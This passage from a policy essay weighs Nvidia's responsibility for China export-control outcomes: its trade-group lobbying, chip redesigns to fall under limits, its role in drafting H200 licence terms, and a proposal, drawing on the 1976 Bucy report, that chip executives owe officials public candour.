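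Nvidia's interest in selling chips is well known, so its own statements about China don't mislead people about its motives. When it speaks through a trade group, it is harder for lawmakers to tell whose view they are hearing. Calling opponents "doomers" is a separate problem, because it invites people to ignore their arguments. The GAIN AI Act was about who gets to buy chips first, so people could support it without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

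Respecting a decision means more than avoiding prosecution. After the first limits on AI chips in 2022, Nvidia designed slower versions for China that fell just within them. When the government banned those in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a limit, she would control the new one the next day. Nvidia obeyed the rules as written, and a government that sets a numerical limit should expect companies to sell products just below it. Still, a company that keeps working around a policy can't credibly claim to support the policy's purpose. Refusing to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China was easier to defend, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and no statute required the payment.

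The last condition matters most for Nvidia's defence, which long relied on the company having found no evidence that customers were diverting its chips. That defence depends on somebody being able to find such evidence, so a company that helps block tracking or tries to steer an investigation can't treat the lack of evidence as proof of its innocence.

### Can Nvidia say that the government decides?

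Huang told senators that the government sets policy and Nvidia complies. Critics say he can't use this defence while paying lobbyists to change the policy. That objection goes too far as a general rule, because people who campaign for lower taxes but still pay what they owe aren't usually considered hypocrites.

People who defend a chipmaker by saying that the government decided usually mean that the company obeyed the law and also that it doesn't have to answer for the danger, because officials weighed it. The second claim holds only if the officials made an informed judgment of their own. Similarly, defendants in American courts can argue that they relied on a lawyer's advice, but only if they told the lawyer all the relevant facts. A chipmaker that gives officials misleading facts can't use their approval as an excuse.

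Teter testified that a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, wanted one set of H200 licence terms for Chinese buyers and asked him to help work them out. Evans reports that Teter sent a draft to prospective customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, and put their edits into a proposal for the government. A congressman asked him about a reported Nvidia proposal that would have applied some customer checks only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter couldn't remember the final figure, but said that more detailed checks on smaller users might have led cloud companies to reject the terms. He also said he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the H200s had ended up.

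Kessler was sensible to ask the seller which terms would work. Officials could have rejected the draft, and they are fully responsible for the licences they issued. Senator Elizabeth Warren said at the Senate hearing that one of the main questions was "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix). But Nvidia helped write the terms, so it can't describe them as the government's decision alone. A company that talks the government out of a safeguard takes on some responsibility for the danger the safeguard was meant to prevent. If Nvidia thought official checks on smaller Chinese users were unworkable, it should have had another way to find out who was using the chips.

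Huang's statement to the Senate contains a similar difficulty. One of his principles is that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. This is close to what the GAIN AI Act would have required. Nvidia could reply that it doesn't need a law because it already puts American customers first. But then the law would have burdened it very little, and it is hard to see why the company fought it so fiercely.

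### The Bucy report

Industry executives haven't always resisted export controls. In 1976 J. Fred Bucy, the president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments, led a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Its report argued that the government was paying too much attention to finished products and too little to "militarily critical technologies", above all design and manufacturing knowledge. A buyer with that knowledge can keep making advanced machines instead of using one until it wears out. Congress adopted much of this in the Export Administration Act of 1979. Barry sees the same principles in today's chip controls.

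Bucy's advice partly served his own company's interests. Texas Instruments sold finished products, which his approach would often have made easier to export, and it had good reason to keep its manufacturing methods from competitors. The approach was also hard to apply, because the official list of critical technologies grew to hundreds of pages. But Bucy made his case on the public record, so anyone could check his reasoning and allow for his interests. Teter also helped the government write export rules, but he worked on a private draft that included the buyers' edits.

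Bucy's distinction doesn't clearly favour either side of the argument about AI chips. A GPU is a finished product, and owning one doesn't teach anybody how to make another, which supports Huang's argument. But a large cluster of GPUs is also equipment for producing AI models, and Bucy's report called for strict control of the equipment that makes critical products.

Barry uses the report to argue that executives owe the government candour. He says people who build powerful technology understand it better than officials do, so they should say publicly what it can do and which uses ought to worry the country, even when this hurts sales. He calls this the "transmission function", and thinks Huang failed at it when Patel asked him what the seller of compute owes. Barry proposes a new public task force in which chip and AI executives would commit to specific judgments in front of defence and intelligence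 officials. Allied suppliers such as ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix would also take part. He doesn't want heavier regulation of Nvidia.

Barry has an interest too. He co-founded Blackbird, a venture firm that invests in defence and dual-use technology, and such firms could benefit from closer ties between the Pentagon and industry. But his argument doesn't depend on trusting him. Officials do need information that only suppliers have, and a public record makes it harder for a company to tell one legislator that something is easy while its trade group tells the rest that it may be impossible.

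The weakness of his proposal is that he treats candour mainly as a duty to the United States. A model that escaped from an American lab could hurt people anywhere, so a supplier should be as frank about its customers in California as about those in China. Nvidia could tell lawmakers how many restricted chips it can't account for and how often its location checks fail. It could also tell them how much its engineers speed up frontier training and how large a cluster a lab now needs to train a model like Mythos. It could do all this while still arguing that it should be allowed to sell to China.
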